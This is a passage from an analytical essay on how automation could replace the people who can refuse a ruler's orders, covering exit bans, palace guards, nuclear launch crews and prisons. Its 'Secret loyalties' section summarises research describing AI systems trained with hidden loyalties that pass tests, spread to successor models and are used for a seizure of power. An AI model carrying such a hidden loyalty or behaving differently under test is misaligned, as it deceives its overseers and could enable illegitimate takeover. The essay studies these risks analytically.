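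Tracing an order shows who can still refuse to carry it out. Someone at the draft office may issue the summons, and could in principle mislay it. After that, no official needs to decide that this man may not travel. A border officer who sees the ban on a screen can still wave him through, but the passport scan may leave a record that the officer did so. If an automatic gate replaces the officer, the man has nobody to persuade. Staff nearby didn't impose the ban and can't lift it, and the office that can may be hundreds of kilometers away and closed for the night.

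A database of exit bans also stops people one at a time, so even a list of a million names produces no crowd that could frighten a guard or win his sympathy. At Bornholmer Strasse, Jäger faced thousands of people who all wanted to cross. Travelers with exit bans arrive on different days and stand in line with people who are free to go. When the gate turns one of them away, the others board their flights.

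Russia's stated purpose for the system is to fill the army, and not every man on the register opposes the government. But the system could also be used against opponents, because a draft office can summon an activist as easily as anyone else.

Exit controls also have ordinary uses. Democracies use them to stop criminal suspects from fleeing and parents from abducting their children, and the United States now photographs foreigners as they leave to find those who overstayed their visas. Software can also protect travelers from a guard who wants a bribe. A database or a face-scanning gate is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment by itself. Such a system is more worrying if officials can add a name without a court's approval, if people learn of their ban only at the airport, and if nobody there has the authority to correct a mistake.

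### A threshold for borders

A state has replaced its exit guards when, on every practical route out, machines can detect people trying to leave, decide whom to stop and physically stop them, and nobody on the spot could let them through. A system that does only one or two of these things leaves a person with some power to refuse.

| System | Detection | Decision to stop | Physical stop |
|---|---|---|---|
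| East German spring guns | Trigger wire | None beyond the wire | Explosive charge |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Cameras and software | A person, or the gun if it has a working automatic mode | Machine gun |
| Gaza gun towers before October 2023 | Sensors, and soldiers watching screens | A soldier, with a commander's approval | Remote-controlled machine gun |
| US surveillance towers | Radar, cameras and software | Agents | Agents |
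| Russian draft register | Passport check | Automatic once the summons counts as served | Border officer, or a gate where one is in use |

East Germany's spring guns are the oldest and simplest machines in the table, and the only ones that certainly did all three without a person. They did so more than fifty years ago, though they stood on only part of one border and never at the Berlin Wall. Better AI would make such a weapon more discriminating, but it isn't needed for one that kills whoever touches a fence.

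Airports are much easier to automate than land borders. A locked glass gate is enough to physically stop a traveler, because someone who can't board usually goes home. A state with only a few international airports and no easy land route could come close to the threshold using equipment many democracies already own. On a long land border, machines have to injure people or hold them until someone arrives, and the state has to install and maintain them along hundreds of kilometers.

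The most closed countries have not yet automated exit control. Human Rights Watch found from satellite images that North Korea built long new fences and thousands of guard posts along its border with China from 2020 onward. North Korea has made escape far harder, but it still depends on guards to staff those posts, and guards on that border had long taken bribes to let people cross.

An observer also has to look at the border guards of neighboring countries. A government can control all its own airports and borders and still lose people through a friendly country whose guards stop blocking their exit. East Germany had no authority over Arpad Bella, and no machine on its own border could have made up for his decision.

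## Palace guards and the ruler's personal security

A ruler's bodyguards protect him from the people he governs with as well as from ordinary people, who are the main threat that riot police and border guards protect him from. The people he governs with have usually been more dangerous. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize.

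The insiders who removed Svolik's 205 rulers were not all guards. They included ministers and party officials, and one of his cases is Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the Cold War, fewer autocrats have fallen to coups and more to revolts. But anyone who wants to seize a ruler by force has to get past his guards or win them over, so a few hundred people can decide whether the attempt succeeds.

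### The guardianship dilemma

A guard force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. International IDEA notes that presidential guard commanders led coups in Niger and Gabon in the summer of 2023. ADF Magazine's *Niger coup underscores dangers of presidential guards* (2023) quotes an analyst who thought Niger's commander had feared for his job. A day after the Niger coup, Liberia's army chief of staff urged governments in the region to limit the power of presidential guards.

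Guards can also bring a ruler down by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think the usual reasoning about coups is flawed, because soldiers who overthrow a government must then defeat its enemies themselves. A strong enemy can therefore keep them loyal, but this is little help to a ruler whose main enemies are in his own cabinet.

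In January 2025, South Korea's Presidential Security Service blocked investigators who had come to arrest President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law. When the investigators returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators detained him. The guards' inaction affected whether Yoon could be arrested, but not who would govern, because parliament had already suspended him.

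Loyal guards are valuable to a ruler during a coup. Matthews studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. In his model, plotters who captured the leader succeeded about 84 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who didn't. They captured him in about 56 percent of attempts when he had no presidential guard independent of the army and 28 percent when he had one. If such a guard affected the outcome only by preventing capture, it would cut the plotters' chance of success from about 58 percent to 42 percent.

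Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a militia of 30,000 in 1975 but no presidential guard, and soldiers stormed his home and killed him. In 1960, the guards of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, held his palace until loyal divisions reached Saigon. But Matthews's capture estimates exclude coups that the guards helped to plan, so they show how much loyal guards help a ruler but not how often guards are disloyal.

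### How rulers made guards loyal before machines

One old solution is to create rival forces that can fight each other. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’État* summarizes research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who found that rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. They don't make attempts less common, and an attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out that this increase occurs because rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup.

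Rulers also put relatives and loyalists in command. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard, gave command of it to his son Qusay, and filled it with Sunnis, loyal tribesmen and kin from his home town. These men expected to lose a lot if he fell. No coup or uprising removed him, and he ruled until the American invasion in 2003.

Other rulers, like Bahrain's king, hire foreigners, who have no relatives in the crowd. A former mercenary who served in Libya under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons said it was easy to disperse protesters in 2011, because his unit would kill three or four people at the front and the others ran away. But foreign guards can betray a ruler too. The mamluks Hume mentioned came from abroad, and they took over Egypt in 1250.

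Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, tested how well a ruler's personal control of the security forces prevents uprisings. They scored every dictatorship from 1946 to 2010 on whether the ruler had created a loyal paramilitary force, controlled the security apparatus directly, chose senior officers himself, purged officers for disloyalty and promoted them for loyalty. Major nonviolent uprisings began in 3.8 percent of the years they studied, and an increase of one standard deviation in personal control lowered that risk by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When uprisings did occur, regimes with more personal control repressed them more harshly, especially in the first year.

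But favoring some units can alienate the others. Chin and colleagues point to Libya, Syria and Yemen, where the security forces split in 2011. They also acknowledge Grundholm's conclusion that protests are more likely to oust personalist dictators. A ruler with a devoted guard and a neglected army may be safe from small protests but very vulnerable to a large uprising.

### When dividing the forces prevents defection

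Dworschak found an even larger effect in 144 campaigns between 1981 and 2006. He measured how far each state had divided its ground forces into separate organizations, such as an army, border police and paramilitaries. His index is 2√j + Σs², where j is the number of forces and s is each force's share of personnel. A country with one force scores 3, and a country with five scores about 5 if the largest has 70 percent of the personnel and the others are equal in size. In his model, the chance that part of the security forces would change sides in a given year of a campaign fell from 76 percent at a score of 3 to 14 percent at a score of 5.

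That fall applies to countries where the risk of a coup is close to the lowest in the data. At the median coup risk, Dworschak's published coefficients imply a fall from about 42 percent to 16 percent. Above a risk of about 2.6, on a scale from −4.5 to 7.7, they imply that dividing the forces makes defection more likely.

Dworschak argues that it matters why a country's forces are divided. India has many forces because it has many kinds of enemy, and each force is trained and equipped for its own task. Soldiers in such forces expect to win, so they have less reason to join the other side. A ruler who fears a coup tends to divide his forces to weaken them, which also leaves them resentful. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and poor, and in 2011 the units least able to handle large protests were the ones that defected.

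So a state can make defection rare without automating anything, and an observer who sees no defection has learned little about machines. Suppose a year of mass protest passes and no unit changes sides. If machines that never refuse had replaced all the forces, this would happen every time. With human forces like those in Dworschak's 14 percent case, it would still happen 86 percent of the time. The quiet year therefore favors the machine explanation by only about 1.16 to 1. In his 76 percent case the ratio would be about 4 to 1, so the same quiet year means more in a country whose forces used to be unreliable. (Dworschak counted only units that openly joined the opposition, so he would have missed officers who simply stood idle.)

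### What AI does for bodyguards now

The best-known robot guard is Spot, a four-legged machine made by Boston Dynamics. In November 2024 the US Secret Service was using it to patrol Donald Trump's Florida residence, Mar-a-Lago, after two apparent attempts to assassinate him that year. According to the BBC's *‘Do not pet’*, the robot was unarmed. Either a person steered it with a joystick or it followed a preset route, and agents walked alongside it. An engineering professor told the BBC that hairspray on its cameras would stop them working properly.

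NewsNation's *Robotic dogs are patrolling Mar-a-Lago to help protect Trump, Secret Service confirms* connects the robots to a Secret Service program called "Autonomous Systems and Technical Robotic Operation". Spot, the robot dog, carried sensors around a garden, but its arrival did not remove any agent's ability to let an attacker in.

The Secret Service's more recent uses of AI also assist its staff. RIA Novosti (2026), citing ABC News, reported that the service had surveillance drones on standby near the White House in September 2026. In *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says*, published the next month, Graham (2026) quoted the service's chief AI officer on using AI to investigate threats and connect scattered pieces of information. The service has good reason to want such help, since threats against the people it protects full-time had risen by more than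 40 percent in a year.

Access control matters more, because opening a door may be the most useful thing a disloyal guard can do for plotters. *Presidential Office Security to Be Managed by Artificial Intelligence* (Kim) reports that South Korea's presidential guards agreed with the science ministry in July 2022 to develop an AI-based security system, including X-ray scanners. A guard still decides who enters when a scanner flags a weapon, but not when the door opens only for faces on a list and no guard can override it. Such a door would still admit a plotting general who is on the list.

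AI could also watch the guards themselves, as it could at a border, though this is not yet a documented practice. It could weaken their power to refuse even if none of them were replaced. Rulers have long used people for this kind of surveillance. *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town* (Matthews, 2022) discusses political officers who worked inside the barracks. But software would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 300 loyal guards each week, it would produce about 156 false accusations a year, and a ruler who acted on them could make loyal guards disloyal.

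Armed machines would be a much bigger change. They would be fairly easy to use on a palace perimeter at night, which is much like the strip that South Korea's sentry gun watches. Protecting a ruler in a crowd or at a dinner would be much harder, because the machine would have to tell an assassin from a waiter in a second or two and avoid shooting guests.

### Who holds the keys?

One reply to fears about automated guards is that they would only give the ruler new insiders to worry about. People have to maintain the machines, update the list of who may enter and hold the control passwords. Any of these people might turn the machines against the ruler or switch them off.

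The ruler could divide control among several officers. Suppose the machines act only when enough of five key holders approve.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Smallest group that could turn the machines on the ruler | Smallest group that could stop them from defending him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more approvals makes betrayal harder but refusal easier, which recreates the guardianship dilemma with five people instead of several hundred. The ruler could avoid this by keeping the only key, but then anyone who captured him might force him to use it. If the machines defended him without needing approval, nobody could refuse during a coup, and the most dangerous person would be whoever could change the machines' instructions beforehand.

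The reply is therefore right that insiders remain, but an insider who alone controlled a force of machines would not need followers. Niger's general needed soldiers to follow him, and any of them could have refused. Automation could make a ruler safer from most of his guards while making one engineer or officer more dangerous to him than any general.

Suppliers can also become insiders. South Korea's presidential guards leased robot dogs under a three-month contract worth about 18 million won. The special counsel suspects that the supplier's head gave the president's wife a watch worth about 50 million won and then secured the contract, according to Financial News (2025). In May 2026 prosecutors asked for 18 months in prison, saying he had exploited his connection with her, according to Asia Economy's *Special Prosecutors Seek Prison Sentence for Businessman Who Gave Luxury Watch*. He had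 earlier suggested that he had done nothing except know her. Nobody has alleged that the robots were unsafe, but if the prosecutors are right, a personal favor helped decide which company's robots patrolled near the president.

### Secret loyalties

Forethought describes AI systems with secret loyalties, insiders that a ruler might never discover. Such a system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else, like a human spy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI developer is most likely to instil such a loyalty, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also do so.

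A secret loyalty could spread in stages. An executive first replaces the developer's human researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models pass the loyalty on to the models they help build. Eventually the army buys robots that run on one of these models. The robots behave perfectly in tests because they act on the loyalty only when he gives the order. In the report's fictional example, the head of an American AI project uses such robots to surround the White House.

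In 2025 the three researchers thought it would be hard to do this to a prominent system unnoticed, because it took a lot of technical work and developers could train only crude deception into models. They expected both obstacles to shrink as AI took over AI research, but acknowledged that detection methods would improve too. Their argument gives a ruler a selfish reason to keep human guards, since he can at least vet a guard by interviewing relatives. It may not persuade a ruler who fears his guards more than his suppliers, or who controls the developer himself.

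An *open* loyalty can be just as important for entrenchment. Forethought imagines military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule about which comes first. An observer should find out whether palace machines protect the office or the person. If they protect the person, they may go on defending a president after a court has removed him. In January 2025, investigators reached Yoon because human guards behaved differently from one visit to the next. Armed machines with orders to admit nobody would have tried to keep the investigators out both times.

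### A threshold for palace security

A state has replaced its palace guards when machines can keep an armed group from seizing the ruler until help arrives, both at home and when he travels, and nobody else can stand the machines down or turn them against him. Mujib's killers came with two battalions, so machines that can only stop a lone gunman fall far short. Spot meets no part of this definition because it can't stop anyone.

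Crossing the threshold would make the ruler safer and also weaken his allies. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can only stop him from taking their share of power by threatening to replace him. If they could no longer reach him, that threat would be much weaker, and a ruler who had shared power with them could come to rule alone. His generals would have much less to bargain with, though he would still need other people to run the country.

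The clearest sign that machines have replaced a ruler's human bodyguards would be that he disarms the guards or moves them out of reach. As long as armed people stand within a few meters of him, they can kill him or let someone else do it, however many machines patrol the fence. A ruler who sends them away trusts the machines, and whoever controls them, more than he trusts his guards.

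## Custody and launch of nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed governments worry both that someone might use a weapon without permission and that someone might refuse to use one when ordered. Guards control access to the weapons, a leader authorizes their use, and crews launch them. Different people can end up holding these three powers.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Many of the troops looking after them swore loyalty to Ukraine, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine could therefore obstruct the warheads' removal but could not fire them, at least not soon. Specialists still disagree about how quickly its engineers could have bypassed the codes. Ukraine eventually traded the warheads for reactor fuel, money and security assurances, and the last ones left in 1996.

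### Locks, keys and spare crews

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or launching one alone. In an American launch center for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. By most accounts, the officers of a British missile submarine could physically launch its missiles without a code from London. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a critic of the system, said the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years, but the Air Force denies ever using that code.

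Locks and codes keep officers from firing without the code, but they can't force a crew that has it to launch. The two-person rule makes refusal easier, since either officer can prevent a launch from that room.

The American system makes up for this with spare crews. Five launch centers, each with two officers, share a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. According to Blair, any two centers can launch all 50, so the missiles would launch even if three crews refused. If each officer independently had a 20 percent chance of refusing, a single crew would fail to launch 36 percent of the time. But at least four of the five crews would have to fail to prevent the squadron's launch, which would happen only about 6 percent of the time. The United States has nine such squadrons, as well as submarines and bombers. Replacing the crews with machines would therefore remove much less power to refuse than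 the number of officers suggests.

Launch officers also know only that they are launching nuclear weapons, not why, and they have only minutes to decide. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of the course and later discharged him. It had a reason to do so, because a deterrent is less convincing if crews debate their orders, but the case suggests that the people most likely to refuse don't stay in the job.

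A few senior officers could stop or delay a nuclear attack that the thousands of people below them could not. An American president has sole authority to order an attack and needs nobody's consent. But the codes he carries only prove who he is, and officers at the Pentagon or Strategic Command have to check his identity and send the order to the crews. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, said that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and that they would look for other options.

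### Four famous cases

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signaling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, and it did so without using the nuclear torpedo it carried. These facts are well documented. In the popular version, the captain wanted to fire, three officers had to agree, and Vasili Arkhipov alone said no. This relies mainly on the recollections of one man aboard, Vadim Orlov, and a captain from the same flotilla doubted that anyone gave an order to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov's later account is about the minutes after surfacing, when American aircraft fired near the submarine and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack. Historians also disagree about whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent. In both versions, Arkhipov restrained a captain who had no order from Moscow, so he wasn't refusing to obey the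 ruler.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and he didn't trust the new system. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. It is uncertain how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radar before the country's leaders decided whether to launch.

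In August 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order from the White House. Newspapers reported within weeks that the Pentagon had been watching for irregular orders. The claim that his instruction specifically covered nuclear launches rests on later recollections, and no written version has surfaced. Nixon never gave such an order, so nobody found out whether the commanders would have checked with Schlesinger first.

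A similar episode in January 2021 is better documented. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed launch procedures with senior officers and told them to involve him. Milley later told Congress that he was following the existing process and had not put himself in the chain of command.

The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev is the only one of the four in which people were fighting over who governed. On 18 August the plotters cut communications at Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea, which disabled the briefcase he would have used to authorize a launch. His defense minister, one of the plotters, had a second briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff had the third. For about three days, the legal president had no working briefcase, and the plotters or officers cooperating with them had the other two.

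It is less clear whether the plotters could have launched anything, because analysts disagree about how far the General Staff could act without the president's permission. According to later accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, air force and navy agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the plotters. The plotters gave no such order, but if the accounts are right, this is the clearest known case of top nuclear commanders preparing to refuse one. The coup collapsed because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament, and having the briefcases did not help the plotters prevent that.

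No crew in these four cases refused a genuine order from its own leader. As far as the public record shows, no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since August 1945, when the American bomber crews obeyed. The crews' power to refuse such an order therefore exists in principle but has not been tested.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s Soviet planners feared that an American strike could kill the country's leaders before they gave an order. A launch crew would then wait for a message that never came. Perimeter, a system that went into service in 1985, was supposed to ensure retaliation anyway. Valery Yarynich, a former rocket forces colonel who worked on it, and the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him, describe roughly this sequence:

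1. The leaders switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the high command.
4. If there have been explosions and the high command is silent, permission to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If these officers go ahead, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

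Hoffman puts the number of officers in the bunker at three. The designers had considered a fully automatic version, often called the Dead Hand, but Hoffman says the Soviet leadership rejected it. Some Russian descriptions suggest that an automatic mode exists, and outsiders can't rule it out. In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, but he didn't say how many people it now needs.

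Perimeter came close to replacing most of the people in a nuclear launch with 1980s electronics. After an attack, only about three people had to cooperate, instead of many crews. But those three had unusually strong power to refuse, because they would know they were about to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike, they could stop it by doing nothing, and everyone who might have replaced them would probably be dead.

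Yarynich argued that the system made the world safer, because a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. The system did little to keep a ruler in office, since it acted only after he was dead. Its one benefit for a living ruler was to make a foreign attempt to kill him more dangerous.

A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. It also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the command of those forces. No public evidence shows that a machine would launch the strike, so "automatically" may only mean that officers have orders in advance.

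### What governments have promised about AI

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements by Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. It quotes an American definition in which a person "in the loop" must select and authorize each target, much like someone operating a machine by remote control, while a person "on the loop" only supervises.

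The statements differ in scope, which matters a great deal for the power to refuse. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover informing that decision and carrying it out.

| Statement | Warning and planning | Decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States and China, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
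| US law, December 2024 | No | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| United States, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

A promise of human control that covers only the decision to launch lets a ruler give the order himself and have machines do everything else, leaving nobody who could refuse him. Britain's 2022 defense AI strategy, which promises "human political control", has the same gap when read by itself. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 and the joint statement by the three Western powers are more useful here because they include the word "executing", which extends human control to carrying out the order. But the word doesn't settle how many people must take part, so one trusted officer might satisfy it.

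The US law comes closest to protecting the crews. Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the section also covers the checking of messages from commanders. But it states a policy, not a prohibition, and it concerns only AI. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) defines AI in this setting as systems trained on large datasets, rather than ones that follow programmed rules. By that definition, a fully automatic Perimeter would not count as AI.

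Congress may go further. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a defense bill that would ban both autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. The bill was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the full House's version with the Senate committee's text. Because the proposed ban also refers to the decision, a machine that only carried out a president's order might comply with it.

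In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems use AI, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United Nations record shows that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and Mennesson and Harjani report that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

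These votes are poor evidence that a government wants machines to launch its weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control and objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear powers also boycotted a conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose 75 members called on them on 4 December 2026 to ensure human control.

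None of these promises comes with a way to check it. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), the November feature in its magazine, calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

### AI that warns and AI that launches

Publicly known work on nuclear AI mostly concerns warning, analysis and security. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems are already partly automated but still rely on people to interpret what they detect. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence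 and look for connections that analysts miss.

It is hard to tell how fast AI is being integrated into nuclear weapons systems. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than other military AI, although work continued on protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that integration was under way without the safety framework it needed. They can both be right, because the Pentagon could be doing a lot of nuclear AI work even if it gives other military AI priority.

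Such software might have helped Petrov. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognize that a sensor was faulty. But Petrov also knew that nobody would sensibly start a nuclear war with five missiles, a fact that was not in the sensor data. A model would have few real cases to learn this from, and Mennesson and Harjani warn that operators under pressure may defer to the model because it seems objective. Agahi cites a conventional strike on an Iranian elementary school in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

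These are mainly dangers of accidental war. A warning officer can prevent a leader from launching by mistake, but has almost no way to stop one who has decided to launch.

One exception is that automating missile warning could weaken senior officers' power to refuse a launch order even if they keep their jobs. Officers who believe that missiles are on their way have a much stronger reason to obey than officers whose screens show no attack. A ruler who could make the warning system show a false attack could use it to overcome their doubts, and this would be easier if one program assembled the whole picture and no analyst saw the raw data. Nobody has reported such a plan.

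### What the weapons can do for a ruler

Soviet leaders lost power in 1991 with tens of thousands of warheads, which were no use against the crowds in their own capital.

Nuclear weapons may protect a ruler from foreign intervention, which is the first argument for giving this role a higher priority. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003 and fell in 2011 after months of NATO bombing, and North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. But foreigners seldom remove rulers. They removed only 16 of the dictators in Svolik's count, or about 5 percent. Deterrence also doesn't usually depend on replacing the crews, because a foreign government that sees even a one in ten chance that the crews will obey already has a very good reason to stay away.

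Custody matters more in a coup or civil war, because the side that holds the weapons has something to bargain with. In April 1961, French generals in Algeria rebelled while France had a nuclear device ready at a test site in the Algerian desert. The government set it off on 25 April, before the revolt was over. Historians disagree about whether it did so to keep the device from the rebels. During Turkey's failed coup in July 2016, the authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, where analysts believed the United States was storing about 50 nuclear bombs. The bombs' locks would have made them hard to use, but Washington would still have had to deal with a rebel commander who surrounded the vault.

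A ruler might also threaten a rebellious region of his own country with nuclear weapons. This threat is hardly believable if human crews must launch them, since some crew members may have family there and few officers would want to destroy a city they hoped to govern. It would be more believable if machines did the launching. This is speculative, as no ruler has tried it, and the fallout could reach his own supporters.

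These arguments support giving launch crews a low priority in most countries and a somewhat higher one where foreign attack is the ruler's main danger, as it may be in North Korea. In every country, guards deserve more attention than launch crews, because a faction can gain a great deal from holding weapons it can't fire, and in a coup it would have to get past the guards to take them.

### When machines would have replaced these people

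A state has replaced its nuclear guards and crews when the ruler can launch the weapons, and keep rivals from seizing them, without needing anyone else who could refuse. That includes the senior officers who pass on the order, so a missile field with no crews would not qualify if a general still had to send the code.

No state is publicly known to have crossed this threshold. Perimeter came close for launch, but it still had duty officers and did not guard the warheads. Sentry guns could do some of the guarding, as on a closed border strip. Moving and maintaining warheads still takes trained people, and a submarine or bomber needs a crew, who could turn back.

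Outsiders would probably not see the last step in automating launch. It might be a software change in a bunker, and a government could keep officers at their desks after their switches no longer had any effect. The inspections that Washington and Moscow used to allow each other covered missiles and warheads, not launch procedures.

Published language is easier to monitor, though a government can lie. If the United States still promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but dropped the word "executing", that would be a reason to ask what had changed. So would a law like North Korea's, a test of new command rockets, or the dismissal of officers who asked how to recognize an unlawful order.

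Satellites can detect some of the people who guard and operate nuclear weapons. In August 1991, American intelligence reportedly saw Soviet mobile missiles returning to their garrisons and took this as a sign that their commanders wanted to stay out of the crisis. Storage sites also need barracks, patrols and shift changes, which are hard to hide for years. If a site's barracks emptied while warheads were still going in and out, machines might have replaced the guards, but the government might also have moved them to a nearby base.

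## Prisons and detention centres

After a disputed presidential election in August 2020, police in Belarus detained almost 7,000 people in four days. Officers packed them into cells and beat many of them, and Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power. If detention centre staff had refused to admit anyone, the police would have had to release people or hold them somewhere like a gymnasium, which needs far more guards than a row of cells.

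Locked cells reduce the number of guards a prison needs, and so the number of people who could refuse to keep prisoners confined. Guards matter most when a door has to be opened to put someone in, take them to a doctor or break up a fight.

### Three weeks without guards in New York

On 17 February 2025, officers at two New York state prisons began an illegal strike that their union had not called. Durr, Schneider and Sutton (2025), in *New York Guard Soldiers, Airmen on Duty for Prison Guard Strike*, count more than 12,000 strikers at 42 of the state's 45 prisons before the strike ended on 10 March. Hell Gate's *A Year Later, Incarcerated New Yorkers Are Still Paying the Price* counts more than 10,000 at 38 of 42 prisons.

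The strikers wanted better pay, more colleagues and the repeal of a state law limiting solitary confinement. They were not refusing to repress anyone. Three days into the strike, the governor announced charges against officers over the death of Robert Brooks, a prisoner whom guards had beaten while he was handcuffed. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that some critics of the prisons doubted the timing was a coincidence. But the strike shows what happens when guards stop working for any reason.

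On the second day, Governor Kathy Hochul called up the National Guard, part-time soldiers whom a governor can command, to fill in at the prisons. At the peak, more than 5,300 of them were working inside, where they counted prisoners, delivered meals and watched the solitary confinement units. Most had not done such work before.

There were far fewer soldiers than strikers. Before the strike, the prisons had about 13,500 security staff, according to VCPost's *New York Cuts 2,000 Prison Jobs as Weeks-Long Wildcat Strike Finally Ends* (2025), or one for every two or three of the roughly 33,000 prisoners. During the strike, there was one soldier or officer for every five prisoners, assuming perhaps 1,500 officers remained, or about one for every four on Hell Gate's count of the strikers. They managed by working long shifts and keeping prisoners in their cells. In the Legal Aid Society's *I’m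 Just Collateral Damage* (2025), prisoners described poor meals, missed showers, a lack of medical care and days on end in their cells. Seven prisoners died in the 22 days, which Hell Gate calls about the usual rate.

So a state can hold people with perhaps half its normal staff if it gives up almost everything else a prison does. Taking in new prisoners was harder. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Incarceration on Rikers Island* reports that the number of people in New York City's main jail waiting for a place in a state prison rose from 101 in February to 875 in June, because prisons short of officers could not accept them on time. A ruler making mass arrests would run into this problem first. Even if guards who stay home don't free anyone, they can quickly limit how many more people the police can lock up.

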